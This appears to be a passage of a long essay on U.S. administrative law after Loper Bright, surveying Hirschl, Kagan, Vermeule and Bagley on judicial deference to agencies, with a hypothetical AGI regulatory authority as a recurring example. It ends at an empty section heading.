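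His complaint about the quality of judges' reasoning does not apply well to statutory cases. Text and precedent may distract judges from the question of whether abortion is a right, but judges should focus on them when deciding what Congress enacted. The complaint applies again when the text does not settle the case. A judge who consults dictionaries to decide whether a model inside a company endangers "the public" may never discuss how dangerous the model is.

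The argument about legitimacy carries over better, though it supports a weaker conclusion. If the citizen asks why an agency's officials got to decide, they can answer that a president chose them and can replace them, and that she had a vote in electing the president. That justification is stronger than a court's but weaker than a legislature's. The heads of an insulated AGI authority could not give it because, like judges, they would have been appointed by some president and the current one could not dismiss them at will.

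Richard Fallon of Harvard replied to Waldron by defending judicial review on the basis of its results. *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* (Fallon 2008) argues that legislatures and courts will both sometimes fail to notice that a law violates rights. Fallon thinks it makes sense to let either institution block the law, because failing to protect an important right is often worse than protecting it too much.

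The same reasoning supports a second veto over agencies wherever wrongful action does more harm than wrongful inaction. It applies well to the case of Thomas Buffington, the veteran who lost part of his disability pay, but less well to an order halting an AI training run, because a judge who wrongly voids that order may let a dangerous run continue.

### Hirschl and juristocracy

Ran Hirschl, a political scientist then at the University of Toronto, asks how judges got the power that Bickel and Waldron question. In *The Political Origins of the New Constitutionalism*, Hirschl (2004) describes a worldwide shift of power from elected bodies to courts, which he calls juristocracy. He argues that the usual explanation, that democracies learned from the Second World War to protect minorities from majorities, cannot explain the timing. Canada adopted its charter of rights in 1982, New Zealand its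 bill of rights in 1990 and Israel two basic laws on rights in 1992, all decades after the war.

Ran Hirschl proposes that established political elites give power to courts when they expect to lose control of the legislature. They accept limits on their own power because the same limits will bind their rivals. Business leaders who want their property protected and judges who want more influence support these elites. The strategy works best where the public trusts judges to be impartial, the elites control judicial appointments, and the courts already tend to share the elites' views.

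South Africa is his most detailed example. For most of the twentieth century, its white rulers opposed judicial review, which a Boer president had called "a principle invented by the Devil". A 1958 statute barred courts from questioning the validity of acts of parliament. As late as 1984, the government argued that a bill of rights would go against Afrikaner political and religious tradition.

In 1986, as it became clear that repression could not sustain apartheid, South Africa's justice minister asked the country's law commission to study human rights. The commission, which had no black members, recommended a bill of rights in 1989. By 1993 the ruling National Party had published its own version, which would restrain a parliament in which the party expected to be a minority. In the negotiations that followed, it pressed for strong property rights and a weak right to strike. The new constitution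 barred arbitrary seizures of property and set up a constitutional court to enforce its limits, and the party's chief negotiator later said they had got what they wanted.

The timing fits Hirschl's theory well, but the motives of the people who create a court do not determine how it will rule. The new court's first landmark rights decision abolished the death penalty, which did not protect white property. The African National Congress, which was about to win power, also accepted the new system, and Hirschl thinks it may have done so to reassure investors.

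Loper Bright does not fit the theory closely. In Hirschl's cases, politicians hand power to judges by adopting a constitution or a bill of rights. In Loper Bright, the Court ended Chevron based on its own reading of a 1946 statute, without a new law from Congress.

Hirschl's theory also gives no reason to prefer agencies. He treats independent central banks and other insulated expert bodies as part of the same trend, because they too put policy beyond the reach of the next elected majority. A government that expected to lose an election might create an insulated AGI authority for this reason and fill it with people who shared its views on AI. On Hirschl's account, a court that later narrowed the authority's powers would be taking them from a body that was itself designed to be insulated from voters.

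Israel's experience suggests that judges can also gain great power by reviewing agencies. Hirschl stresses the basic laws of 1992, but Dotan (2023), in *Israel's Constitutional Moment*, argues that constitutional law was always marginal there. He traces the courts' power to the administrative law they developed in the 1980s. One of their tools was a doctrine that let judges overturn government decisions as unreasonable. In 2023 parliament barred courts from applying it to decisions by the government and its ministers. In early 2024 the Supreme Court struck down that restriction by 8 votes to 7, as Cohen-Eliya (2024) recounts in a sharply critical essay, *Israel's Juristocracy*.

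Sarnoff fears this sequence in the United States, with judges expanding their review of the executive, the legislature trying to limit it, and judges voiding the limit. The Israeli ruling concerned whether official decisions were reasonable, not what statutes meant, and Israel has no single written constitution that its courts and parliament both accept as settled. The ruling still shows that a legislature's power to respond to the courts depends partly on the judges.

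### Kagan's dissent

Kagan's dissent, which Justices Sotomayor and Jackson joined, applies the democratic objection directly to agencies. She begins with real disputes, because she thinks abstract talk about "law" hides what judges will have to decide:

- **Proteins.** The Food and Drug Administration regulates biological products, including any "protein". Does an alpha amino acid polymer count?
- **Squirrels.** The Fish and Wildlife Service protects "distinct" populations of endangered animals. Are Washington State's western gray squirrels distinct because they live apart from the others, even if their genes hardly differ?
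- **Hospital wages.** Medicare adjusts payments to hospitals for wage levels in their "geographic area". Is that a city, a county or a metropolitan area?
- **Grand Canyon flights.** Congress ordered a "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in the park. How many flights does that allow, and for how many hours a day?

In each case, Kagan argues, a judge can use every tool of interpretation and still find more than one reasonable answer. She gives three reasons why Congress would want the agency to choose among them. First, agencies employ scientists who understand polymers and squirrels. She writes of the polymer question, "I don't know many judges who would feel confident resolving that issue." Second, agency staff know how a program works and can gather data or consult the hospitals. Third, many of these choices are trade-offs between competing goods, such as air tours and quiet.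 Agency heads answer for such trade-offs to a president, who answers to voters, while judges answer to neither.

Roberts called Chevron's presumption a fiction. Kagan replied that courts use similar presumptions all the time, such as the one that US statutes do not apply abroad, and that Congress can always reject them.

Roberts thinks a judge who keeps working will find the best reading of a statute. Kagan thinks that in cases like these there is none to find, even after all possible interpretation, and that a judge who announces one has made a policy choice. The squirrel example supports her view, since dictionaries and canons can't be used to determine how much genetic difference makes a population distinct. The Grand Canyon example is less damaging to the majority because Roberts treats flexible words like "substantial" as delegating discretion, so a court might still let the agency decide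 how many flights are too many.

Gorsuch answered the argument about expertise by citing the Court's own record. Since 2016, he noted, it had decided intricate disputes about Medicare, water pollution and immigration without deferring under Chevron, and as far as he knew, no Justice had called deference necessary to an intelligent decision. That record shows that judges can decide technical cases without deference, but not that they decide them well. Agencies can still explain the science to a judge and earn respect for their views under Skidmore, but a judge who does not understand the explanation is free to reject it.

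Kagan's point about accountability has become stronger for ordinary agencies since June 2026, when the Court gave the president control over most agency heads. It fails for an insulated AGI authority, whose heads would stay in office whoever won the election. Kagan listed the rules that will "constrain the development of A.I." among the matters courts would now control. If an insulated authority wrote those rules, she could still argue that its staff understood AI better than judges do. But knowing how likely a model is to escape does not settle how much risk the public should bear, and the authority's heads would have little more of a mandate than a judge to decide that.

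### The charge that the Court is enlarging its own power

Kagan also accused the majority of making itself "the country's administrative czar". Many legal scholars agree with her. In *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence*, Desai reports that Abbe Gluck called the decision a "judicial power grab" and that Rachel Barkow described a revolution that favored unelected judges over politically accountable officials. In a summary by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2024), Andrew Mergen of Harvard describes the Court as "aggrandizing power in itself".

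If the APA requires courts to judge legal questions independently, the charge fails, because the majority only obeyed Congress. Kagan disputed that reading, pointing out that Section 706 does not specify a standard of review for those questions, although Congress called for fresh review by name in another part of the section. Louis Jaffe and Kenneth Culp Davis, two leading scholars of the period, thought courts could still defer under the Act. No Justice suggested otherwise in the years after 1946, and the Court went on deferring in some cases. If Kagan is right that the Act permits either approach, the majority chose the one that gave judges more power.

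Kagan also objected to the majority's argument that the Court's failure to apply Chevron since 2016 was a sign that the rule had weakened. She said the Court had stopped applying the rule because it was getting ready to overrule it.

In The Regulatory Review's *The Imperial Supreme Court*, University of Pennsylvania law professor Kate Shaw sees Loper Bright as part of a broader pattern. She notes that in the same term the Court also took away one of the Securities and Exchange Commission's main enforcement tools. She compares Loper Bright with Dobbs, the 2022 decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion. She argues that in both cases the Court claimed to be returning power to elected officials while moving the law in an undemocratic direction.

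Shaw cites Ohio v. EPA, where the first published version of the majority opinion referred five times to "nitrous oxide", which is laughing gas, when it meant the nitrogen oxides that cause smog. She also notes that the Court used six diagrams and an animation from a gun-rights group's brief when it ruled that the government could not ban bump stocks, devices that make a semiautomatic rifle fire much like a machine gun.

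Both examples are good evidence that judges are amateurs in technical fields, but we can't learn much about Loper Bright from them, because the Court decided both cases before it overruled Chevron. Ohio v. EPA also concerned the agency's reasoning, which Chevron never covered.

The article in Resources shows how much power judges can gain by deciding which questions count as legal. In 2024 the EPA set greenhouse gas standards for cars and expected them to raise the market share of electric vehicles by 9 to 14 percentage points. Opponents argued that Congress had not clearly allowed the agency to force a "fundamental shift" in transportation. Whether an increase of that size is a fundamental shift is a question for engineers and economists, but a judge who applies the major questions doctrine can treat it as a question of law.

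Some scholars think the charge is overstated. Desai, who teaches law at the University of Wisconsin, calls Loper Bright a declaration of independence from the executive, meant to establish that courts have the final word on law. He notes that the majority did not criticize any agency reading that courts had upheld under Chevron, and that it kept delegated discretion and Skidmore respect. He expects judges to weigh much the same considerations as before. Even Sarnoff, who accuses the Court of having "arrogated power", concedes that the formal change matters only when a judge finds an agency's reading reasonable but unpersuasive. He suspects such cases are rare, but worries that judges will be harder to persuade when they no longer hear the word "deference".

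Part of the disagreement is that Desai is predicting how often outcomes will change, while the critics object to who has the final say. A court that usually agrees with agencies still has more power than it did when it had to accept their reasonable readings. But if judges seldom use that power, they have taken over much less policy than phrases like "administrative czar" imply.

### The majorities that appoint the judges

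The critics also assume that judges stand apart from elected majorities, which Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, disputed in *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957). He examined the cases in which the Supreme Court had struck down federal statutes and concluded that its views never differed for long from those of national lawmaking majorities. Presidents choose Justices and the Senate confirms them, and a new Justice had joined the Court every 22 months on average, so a president could expect to appoint about two in a four-year term. The Court could delay the policies of a lasting national majority, as it did when it struck down parts of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the 1930s, but it could not block them permanently.

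Dahl's finding weakens Bickel's objection, but it offers less reassurance about agency cases today. Dahl studied the Supreme Court's constitutional rulings, while lower courts decide nearly all disputes about agencies. Vacancies on the Supreme Court have also become less regular. None opened between 1994 and 2005, and Jimmy Carter appointed no Justices in four years, while Donald Trump appointed three in his first term. A majority may now have to wait much longer to change the Court than Dahl's average suggests. AI changes too quickly for an authority that lost its power over internal training runs to wait for two Justices to retire.

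Politicians have also built up the courts deliberately. *The Political Construction of Administrative Law* traces the power of American judges less to Marbury than to statutes such as the Judiciary Act of 1789, in which the First Congress set up the federal courts. Elected officials gave power to both courts and agencies because both could take over some of the work, supply expertise, and take the blame for unpopular decisions. On this view, Bickel's difficulty "makes little sense", because elected officials gave the power away freely.

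The fact that politicians create judicial power is a good answer to anyone who claims that judges stole all of it. But voters may still be unable to control how judges use that power, since a legislature can freely create an institution that later majorities cannot easily change. Hirschl finds judicial power alarming because politicians create it.

Elected officials helped end Chevron, but through appointments rather than legislation. Gorsuch had attacked the rule in a well-known opinion in 2016, when he was an appeals judge. Trump nominated him to the Supreme Court the following January, and the Senate confirmed him. The voters who elected that president and Senate therefore influenced how courts review agencies, but their influence will last as long as Gorsuch stays on the bench. By contrast, voters who choose a president for his environmental policy can expect new EPA leadership within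 months and can replace it four years later.

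## Vermeule's case for judges giving way to agencies

Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor who thinks courts should defer to agencies on both law and policy, disagrees with both defenders and critics of Loper Bright. He thinks the decision has moved little power in either direction, based on a theory about judges he developed long before 2024. In his view, judges spent most of a century giving authority to agencies because legal reasoning led them to, and they will keep doing so under another name.

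Vermeule (2016), in *Law's Abnegation*, set out the theory in full. He uses "abnegation" to mean judges giving up power for reasons internal to law. The title is a reply to *Law's Empire*, the 1986 book in which the philosopher Ronald Dworkin pictured law as an empire and judges as its princes. Dworkin thought a sound interpretation of the law must both fit the existing texts and precedents and justify them. Vermeule applies that test to agencies, which Dworkin ignored, and concludes that deference passes it. The book defends restraint by judges and does not claim that agencies restrain themselves.

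### The compromise in Crowell v. Benson

Vermeule starts from Crowell v. Benson, a 1932 Supreme Court case about a federal agency that decided compensation claims from injured maritime workers. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes had to say how much of a court's usual work Congress could give to such a body. *The Legality of Administrative Law*, the first chapter of Vermeule's book, breaks his answer into four parts:

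1. Courts decide every question of law for themselves.
2. In disputes between the government and a citizen, Congress may give an agency the final word on the facts.
3. In disputes between two citizens, such as a worker and an employer, an agency may find the facts, and courts accept its findings if substantial evidence supports them.
4. Courts still decide two kinds of fact for themselves: "jurisdictional facts", on which the agency's power under the statute depends, and "constitutional facts", on which Congress's own power depends. Whether an injury happened on navigable waters mattered in this way, because Congress was using its authority over maritime cases.

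Congress followed much of this outline in the APA, and the first part is close to what Roberts found there in 2024.

Vermeule thinks Hughes's opinion was inconsistent. Hughes praised agencies for deciding claims quickly, expertly and cheaply, but he also warned of "a government of a bureaucratic character alien to our system". If speed, expertise and low cost were good reasons to trust an agency on facts, lawyers would eventually ask why they were not also good reasons to trust it on law.

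### How the compromise came apart

The rule that courts decide all questions of law first weakened when the Supreme Court deferred to the labor board in Hearst, a 1944 case about newspaper sellers. Roberts distinguishes Hearst from cases about pure questions of law, but Vermeule doubts that judges can draw that line, because whether a newspaper seller is an employee is at once a question of law, fact and policy. According to Vermeule's *Portrait of an Equilibrium*, courts struggled with the distinction for another generation. Then, in Chevron, they adopted a general presumption that Congress wanted them to defer.

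Judges also stopped deciding for themselves the facts on which an agency's power depends. In City of Arlington v. FCC (2013), the Supreme Court said there was no coherent difference between questions about an agency's "jurisdiction" and other questions about its statutory authority. Agencies therefore received Chevron deference even on the limits of their own power, which Vermeule admits would shock a traditional lawyer. The category of constitutional facts lost most of its content after 1937, when the Court stopped reading Congress's power over interstate commerce narrowly.

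Crowell barely covered general rules, because agencies in the 1930s mostly decided individual cases. By the 1970s rulemaking was central to their work, and some judges responded by demanding extra procedures and long explanations. In Vermont Yankee (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the extra procedures, but courts kept reviewing agencies' explanations. Of Hughes's four parts, only the two that favored agencies survived.

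### Whether a second decision is worth having

Vermeule thinks one question lies behind all of these changes. Once an agency has decided something, does a second decision by a court improve the result enough to justify the delay and expense? Hughes thought it usually did not on ordinary facts, since a court that reheard every compensation claim would leave the agency with no purpose, but he assumed courts were better at deciding questions of law. Vermeule replies that under modern statutes the answer to a legal question often depends on what each reading would do in practice and which result is worth having. He argues that agencies know more than judges about the practical effects and have more democratic authority to choose between them.

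Vermeule goes furthest on decisions that officials make without knowing the relevant facts. Evan Bernick's critical review of the book for the Federalist Society recounts one example. In 2007 the Fish and Wildlife Service took the Yellowstone grizzly off the list of threatened species, although the whitebark pine, one of the bear's food sources, might decline. The Service reasoned that grizzlies adapt easily to other food. In 2011 a federal appeals court called this arbitrary because the Service had no evidence that the population would hold steady as the pines disappeared. Vermeule points out that there was no evidence either way and no affordable means of getting any. He thinks the Service had good reason to decide something, even without a decisive reason for the option it picked, and that courts should openly accept such choices.

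An AGI authority would often be in the same position. If nobody can tell whether a half-trained model will be dangerous, a court that followed Vermeule would uphold the authority's decision whether it halted the training run or let it continue.

Vermeule concedes that deference leaves officials more room for error and abuse. He thinks the benefits outweigh this risk because agencies also prevent abuses by private companies, and because Congress cannot change policy fast enough. Bernick answers that Vermeule never shows that they do. Industries sometimes capture the agencies that regulate them, and an agency that needs only some valid reason for its decision can easily hide the real one. Vermeule suggests that judges can expose hidden motives by checking whether an agency's conclusions fit its findings. But as Bernick notes, Vermeule also says that agencies should not have to explain themselves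 to the satisfaction of generalist judges.

Vermeule's appeal to democratic authority also fails, as Kagan's does, for an insulated AGI authority, whose heads would not answer to an elected president.

### Principles that bind agencies

The claim that agencies are subject to principles of their own comes from a later book, *Law and Leviathan* (2020), which Vermeule wrote with his Harvard colleague Cass Sunstein. They took the principles from Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher who asked in the 1960s what a system must do to count as law. According to *Redemption Without Repentance* in the Claremont Review of Books, Fuller held that such a system must govern by rules instead of case-by-case decisions. People must be able to find, understand and obey the rules. The rules must be consistent and fairly stable, apply only to future conduct, and match what officials actually do.

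Sunstein and Vermeule argue that courts already hold agencies to these standards most of the time. Judges make agencies follow their own rules, and they strongly disfavor retroactive ones. An agency must defend its decision with the reasons it gave when it acted, not with reasons its lawyers thought of later. It also needs a stronger justification for dropping a policy that people have come to rely on. In 2020 the Supreme Court stopped the Trump administration from ending DACA, a program that protected immigrants known as "dreamers" from deportation, because officials had not seriously considered how those immigrants had relied on it.

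*Is the Modern Administrative State Irredeemable?*, an extract from the book in Church Life Journal, calls these doctrines "surrogate safeguards". They are meant to give critics of agencies some of the protection they want from the separation of powers, while leaving agencies broad discretion.

The principles constrain agencies mainly because judges enforce them, often through doctrines that judges themselves created. *Law and Leviathan* therefore depends on courts being willing to rule against agencies, while *Law's Abnegation* praises them for deferring. The two books are compatible as long as judges leave the choice of policy to the agency and insist that it follow its own rules and give its real reasons. But the more judges defer, the weaker the safeguards become. The reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books doubts that the safeguards matter much to Vermeule, who has argued elsewhere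 that administrative law cannot constrain the executive and is right not to try.

Other critics think the list of principles is too short. Law & Liberty's *Leviathan's Apologists* points out that Fuller was writing about legislation, so he did not discuss the right to a neutral judge. That omission matters when the same agency writes a rule, accuses a company of breaking it and decides the case. In the halt-order example, Fuller's principles would help the AI company if the authority had ignored its own published safety test, but not if the test was clear, consistent and far too strict.

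In *A Fuller Picture of Internal Morality*, the Stanford law professor Mila Sohoni asks who holds the courts to Fuller's principles. Her example is Gundy v. United States (2019), in which a sex offender argued that Congress had given the attorney general unlimited power over a registration law. Four Justices voted to uphold the law because they found that it limited this power by requiring the attorney general to register offenders "as soon as feasible". Eleven appeals courts had considered the same kind of challenge, and none had found that limit. Congress could hardly have known how the Court would read its words. An agency this unpredictable may lose in court, but nobody can make the Supreme Court follow Fuller's principles.

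### The deference dilemma

*The Deference Dilemma* (Vermeule, 2024), written while Loper Bright was still before the Supreme Court, describes two pressures on the Justices. One is the need for legitimacy. Louis Jaffe argued in 1965 that Americans accept powerful agencies only because an independent court can check whether they obey the law. He meant this more as an observation about public psychology and legal culture than as constitutional theory.

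The other pressure comes from the way Congress writes statutes. The Toxic Substances Control Act, for example, refers to an "unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". Someone has to decide how much risk is unreasonable, and Vermeule thinks judges badly want to leave that decision to others.

Vermeule gives four reasons why judges return to deference. The first is the logic of Chevron. When Congress leaves a gap, only the court or the agency can fill it, and legal training doesn't teach judges how much risk is too much. The second is the Supreme Court's workload. If every appeals court interprets technical statutes independently, those courts will disagree more often and the Justices will have to settle more disputes.

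His third reason, which he thinks is probably the most likely to preserve deference, is that judges know their own limits. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the Chevron opinion, reportedly told his colleagues when they privately discussed the case, "When I am confused, I go with the agency." His last reason is that judges like doctrines that let them avoid defining a difficult term. Vermeule thinks both Chevron and the major questions doctrine do this, although most people see the two as opposites. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Court rejected the EPA's climate plan as too extraordinary for the words Congress had used, so it never had to say exactly what "best system of emission reduction" means.

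Skidmore respect does not free judges from this burden. Under it, judges give weight to persuasive views, but experts disagree, so a judge who does not understand AI would still have to decide whether the authority's scientists or the company's were more persuasive about the risk.

### Monaghan's argument and "Loper Bright delegation"

Vermeule found a way out in a 1983 article by Henry Monaghan, a law professor at Columbia. Monaghan argued that independent judgment and deference are compatible:

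1. The court interprets the statute for itself, without giving the agency's view any special authority.
2. It may conclude that Congress gave the agency a choice, either in so many words or by implication.
3. The court then decides how far that choice extends and upholds any reasonable decision within those limits.

On this account, the judge reads the statute as letting the agency choose, and so never accepts a reading that the judge thinks is wrong. For example, a judge might conclude that "unreasonable risk" lets the AGI authority decide how much risk is acceptable. The authority would then have as much freedom on that point as Chevron would have given it.

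Before *Loper Bright*, Vermeule wrote that one of the two most interesting possibilities was for the Court to overrule *Chevron* nominally and bring most of it back through Monaghan's argument. In *Chevron By Any Other Name* (2024), he wrote that this had happened "almost exactly". Roberts cites Monaghan's article in the passage recognizing delegated discretion. Vermeule calls the new arrangement "Loper Bright delegation" and applies it to Justice Kagan's Grand Canyon example. A court that would once have called the statute's words ambiguous and deferred to the agency can now say that the best reading of those words lets the agency decide how much quiet is enough.

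Judges must now find a delegation in the particular statute instead of presuming one whenever a statute is ambiguous. Vermeule describes this as a move from wholesale to retail. He does not expect it to matter much, because judges applying Chevron also had to study each statute to see whether it was ambiguous. He suspects that the majority wanted to give the conservative legal movement a visible victory without the disruption of real independent review.

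He developed the point in a later article for the Supreme Court Review, which The Regulatory Review's *Delegated Discretion is the New Deference* summarizes. He argues that courts can also defer to agencies under Skidmore, and that Hearst remains good law because judges now treat applying broad terms to complex facts as policymaking. He expects "some large but uncertain fraction" of the old Chevron cases to have the same outcome as before, but acknowledges that the decision may make lower courts more willing to rule against agencies in marginal cases.

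If Vermeule is right, judges will mostly decline to use the power to decide technical questions that they claimed in Loper Bright. The decision would then have neither restored the separation of powers nor made judges the country's administrators.

### Legal logic or politics

Michael Greve agrees that courts deferred to agencies more and more from the 1930s on, and he admires Vermeule's account of why a second decision by a court may not be worth having. But in Law & Liberty's *Adrian's Abnegation* he offers a simpler explanation. Franklin Roosevelt's supporters appointed the judges, and people who shared their outlook later ran the law schools and trained the next generation. Greve also suspects that judges found these cases dull and deferred to save themselves work. Vermeule does not deny that politics and economics played a part, but he does not say how large it was.

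Greve's explanation has the advantage of also explaining the end of Chevron, since the doctrine changed with the Court's membership. Vermeule's theory explains why deference grew, but it can explain the 2024 decision only if that decision changed very little. Appointments do not account for everything, though. Justice Scalia, a Reagan appointee, wrote the opinion in City of Arlington that extended deference to an agency's reading of the limits of its own power, and Justice Thomas joined it. Conservative judges then still found the arguments for deference convincing.

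Bernick objects that judges may have had no right to give this power away. If the Constitution requires them to use independent judgment, they abdicate that duty by giving the power up, even if they do so sincerely and voluntarily. Vermeule would answer that judges were exercising judicial power when they gave it up, since they reached that decision by interpreting statutes. That reply assumes they interpreted the statutes correctly, which Bernick disputes.

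### Whether the decision refutes the theory

*Law's Abnegation* describes the law as tending toward deference to agencies, and predicts that the administrative state would return with judges' help if someone abolished it. Vermeule traces this tendency to a seventeenth-century maxim of the English judge Edward Coke, that interpretation in doubtful matters always favors the king. Bernick replies that Coke was complaining about judges who gave in to royal pressure, and that better legal arguments can lead judges to abandon deference, since they adopted it because of legal arguments.

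Loper Bright, which overruled Chevron, is strong evidence for Bernick. Vermeule had called a world in which judges decide all legal questions independently "unimaginable". His *Neo-?* (2020) said that Chevron would very probably survive, because the Court had just kept the similar rule for agencies' readings of their own regulations. Sohoni lists him with Thomas Merrill, a historian of the Chevron doctrine who also misjudged the Court, thinking in 2022 that it was unlikely to overrule Chevron.

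*Neo-?* was a reply to Jeffrey Pojanowski, who wanted courts to review law strictly and policy lightly. Vermeule mainly objected that Hughes had tried this in 1932 and it had failed within about a decade. Pojanowski thought it had failed because judges of that period interpreted statutes loosely, according to their purposes, and that judges who kept closer to the text could make it work. Vermeule answered that lawyers have watched too many Justices insist that the same statute "clearly" means opposite things to believe again that every statute has one right answer. The tariff case, in which the Loper Bright majority split three to three over the meaning of one statute, supports him.

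He also found a problem in Pojanowski's plan that now affects Loper Bright. When courts review a policy choice, they ask whether the agency considered the right factors, and the statute determines which factors those are. Suppose the AGI authority refuses to halt a training run because a halt would let foreign competitors catch up, and the statute does not mention competition. Under Chevron, the authority could generally decide whether competition was relevant. If that is now a question of law for the judge, the judge has a large say over policy while claiming to review it lightly.

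If the line between law and policy is as unstable as Vermeule thinks, judges can move it in their own favor as easily as in the agency's, so that argument does not suggest that little power has moved. He answers that judges will not want to move it in their own favor. In *Neo-?* he argued that no court ruling, statute or constitutional amendment could prevent a confused judge from quietly going along with the agency, so the real choice is between open and hidden deference.

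This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test by reading opinions, because a judge who sides with the agency could be secretly deferring or could simply agree with it. Outcomes are better evidence. In early counts, agencies won 89 percent of the cases in which courts found delegated discretion, which fits Vermeule's theory. But agencies' overall success also depends on how often courts find such discretion, and they have not always found it where Chevron would have helped the agency. On net neutrality, for example, the D.C. Circuit deferred to the FCC in 2019, but the Sixth Circuit, ruling after Loper Bright, did not.

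### Scholars who think Chevron survived

Several other scholars share Vermeule's view of the opinion. *Loper Bright's Disingenuity* (2025), in the University of Pennsylvania's law review, applies the new method to the facts of Chevron and reaches the same result the Court did in 1984. Its conclusion is less comforting than his, because it also warns that judges looking for the "best" reading can easily end up choosing policy.

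*Chevron Was Not, and Cannot Be, Overruled* argues that most modern statutes instruct an agency to carry out a policy rather than set rules for the public. A judge who interprets these statutes independently will therefore usually find that they give the agency discretion. The article predicts that most conscientious judges will leave complex technical decisions alone, but acknowledges that courts will strike down some regulations they would once have upheld.

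Even some opponents of Chevron expect deference to continue. Jack Beermann says in *Chevron Deference Is Dead, Long Live Deference* that the Court overruled Chevron and returned to the Skidmore factors, as he had urged it to do fourteen years earlier. Dorf (2026), by contrast, thinks the Court was wrong to end deference, and he extends Monaghan's argument. He writes that judges always have to identify what somebody else has authoritatively decided in order to say what the law is, so deferring to others is a normal part of their work.

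Sohoni reports that Merrill thinks the outcome depends on how broadly the Supreme Court defines delegation. A broad definition would give agencies back much of the flexibility they had under Chevron, and a narrow one would leave them little. A narrow definition would threaten an AGI authority's power to define "the public" more than its power to decide how much risk is "unreasonable".

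## Bagley's case against more procedure and more review

Roberts, Kagan and Vermeule disagree about whether judges or agencies should decide what a statute means. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, is more concerned with whether agencies can act effectively. In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), he argues that American law puts so many obstacles in front of agencies that they act late, act weakly or give up.

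Bagley is a Democrat, and he wrote the article mainly for other progressives. He begins by noting that Republicans in Congress have proposed bills such as the Regulatory Accountability Act, which would make agencies hold oral hearings with cross-examination before they issue major rules. Democrats oppose these bills because they expect the extra steps to stop regulation. By the same logic, cutting procedure should help supporters of regulation, so he finds it puzzling that Democrats did not try to streamline administrative law even in 2009 and 2010, when they held Congress and the White House.

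### What Bagley means by proceduralism

Bagley defines proceduralism as "the full panoply of formal legal obstacles" that an agency must clear to complete an action. An agency that faced no such obstacles could decide however it liked and never explain itself. At the other extreme, it would have to conduct every conceivable study, consult everyone with an interest and survive the strictest judicial review before taking even a trivial action. Bagley calls the choice between these extremes an optimization problem, in which efficiency, legal rights and public accountability compete. He admits that people disagree about the right balance and that little good evidence exists about what most procedures achieve.

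Most of the obstacles are newer than the APA. The 1946 Act requires an agency making a rule to give notice, accept comments and publish a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. In the 1960s and 1970s, courts began to require agencies also to disclose their evidence in advance, answer every important comment, and start again if the final rule was not a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. Liberal lawyers who had stopped trusting agencies and conservatives who feared zealous regulators both supported these changes. Since the Reagan years, most agencies have also needed approval for significant rules from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a small White House office.

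### Who benefits from strict review

Bagley agrees that judges justify these rules in neutral terms but denies that the effects are neutral. The usual defense of the rules is that they bind everyone equally. In State Farm, the source of modern arbitrary-and-capricious review, the Supreme Court refused to review an agency more leniently for removing a car safety requirement. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule wrote in 2015 that administrative law "lacks any kind of ideological valence". Bagley argues that every level of strictness favors somebody, because stricter review helps whoever would lose from an agency's action and hurts whoever would gain from it.

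Bagley thinks the present level of procedure and review favors the status quo. Each required step takes staff time, and a few busy managers oversee most of the steps, so work backs up. Delay gives opponents time to lobby, and a new president may take office before the agency finishes. If it does finish, someone will probably sue over any important rule. Bagley cites research showing that about one in three challenges succeeds. Agencies know this, so they drop or soften rules they expect to have to defend, which gives judges influence over many rules that never reach a court.

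So far, this argument applies to repealing a rule as much as to making one. Bagley accepts that courts repeatedly stopped the first Trump administration from suspending Obama-era rules without taking the proper steps. But he gives two reasons why procedure still burdens regulators more than deregulators.

Officials who want less regulation can often get it by doing nothing, and courts seldom review inaction. In 2017 the EPA moved agents who investigated environmental crimes onto its administrator's security detail, and no court could have prevented it. Even a successful lawsuit over inaction may achieve little. In Massachusetts v. EPA, the Supreme Court set no deadline for a new decision on greenhouse gases, and the Bush administration left office without making that decision.

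Bagley's other reason is that the world keeps changing. New risks call for new rules, which are hard to make, and old rules become easier to justify repealing as they come to look outdated. His 2019 list of new risks included artificial intelligence.

Jason and Susan Webb Yackee offer some evidence against Bagley. They counted federal rules over several decades and found that agencies still issued many of them, fairly quickly. Bagley replies that most of these rules were routine, and that an agency afraid of lawsuits may issue several weak rules instead of one strong one. His reply is reasonable, but it leaves his main claim hard to test, because nobody can count the rules that agencies never tried to make.

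### Whether procedure makes agencies legitimate

Lawyers often defend procedure as the price of legitimacy, as Louis Jaffe did for judicial review. Bagley separates two versions of this defense.

Bagley rejects the legal argument for more procedure, which is that it makes up for the lack of separation of powers in agencies that make rules, enforce them and decide cases. He answers that Congress created the agencies by ordinary legislation, and that agencies have combined these functions since the first years of the republic. He adds that if the combination did violate the Constitution, a comment period would not cure it.

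The other version concerns public trust. Bagley points to trusted institutions that follow few of the usual procedures. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates without asking for public comment and faces little judicial review, yet in a 2018 poll 63 percent of Americans viewed it favorably and 19 percent unfavorably. The APA exempts military functions, and confidence in the military has stayed high. For years the Internal Revenue Service skipped steps that other agencies followed, and most people still paid their taxes.

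These examples show that an agency can keep the public's trust without much procedure, but not that other agencies could cut procedure without losing trust, since people may like the Federal Reserve for its results or the military for its sacrifices. Bagley's fourth example, the police, is partly evidence against his argument. They work under few procedural rules and are popular overall, but he acknowledges that they struggle for legitimacy in minority communities, whose members have the most reason to want limits on them. He also allows that fair procedure matters to individuals whose rights are at stake, but doubts that it matters much to corporations, which mostly weigh the cost of disobeying.

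His best evidence that procedure can damage trust is the fight over the Clean Water Act. In 2014 the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers proposed to cover wetlands within "reasonable proximity" of certain other waters. They received over a million comments on the rule as a whole. Most of the comments on this definition called it too vague or too broad, and the most common request was for a fixed distance. The agencies agreed and wrote fixed distances into the final rule. A group of states then sued, arguing that the final rule had strayed too far from the proposal, although many of them had asked for the change. The Sixth Circuit blocked the rule nationwide.

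The Trump administration later suspended the rule, and a court in South Carolina blocked the suspension because the agencies had skipped notice and comment. By 2019 roughly half the states were under the new rule and half under older ones. This was poor government, but the same procedures that stopped Obama's rule also stopped Trump's attempt to suspend it, so the case supports Bagley's claim about the status quo better than his claim about deregulation.

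### Whether procedure prevents capture

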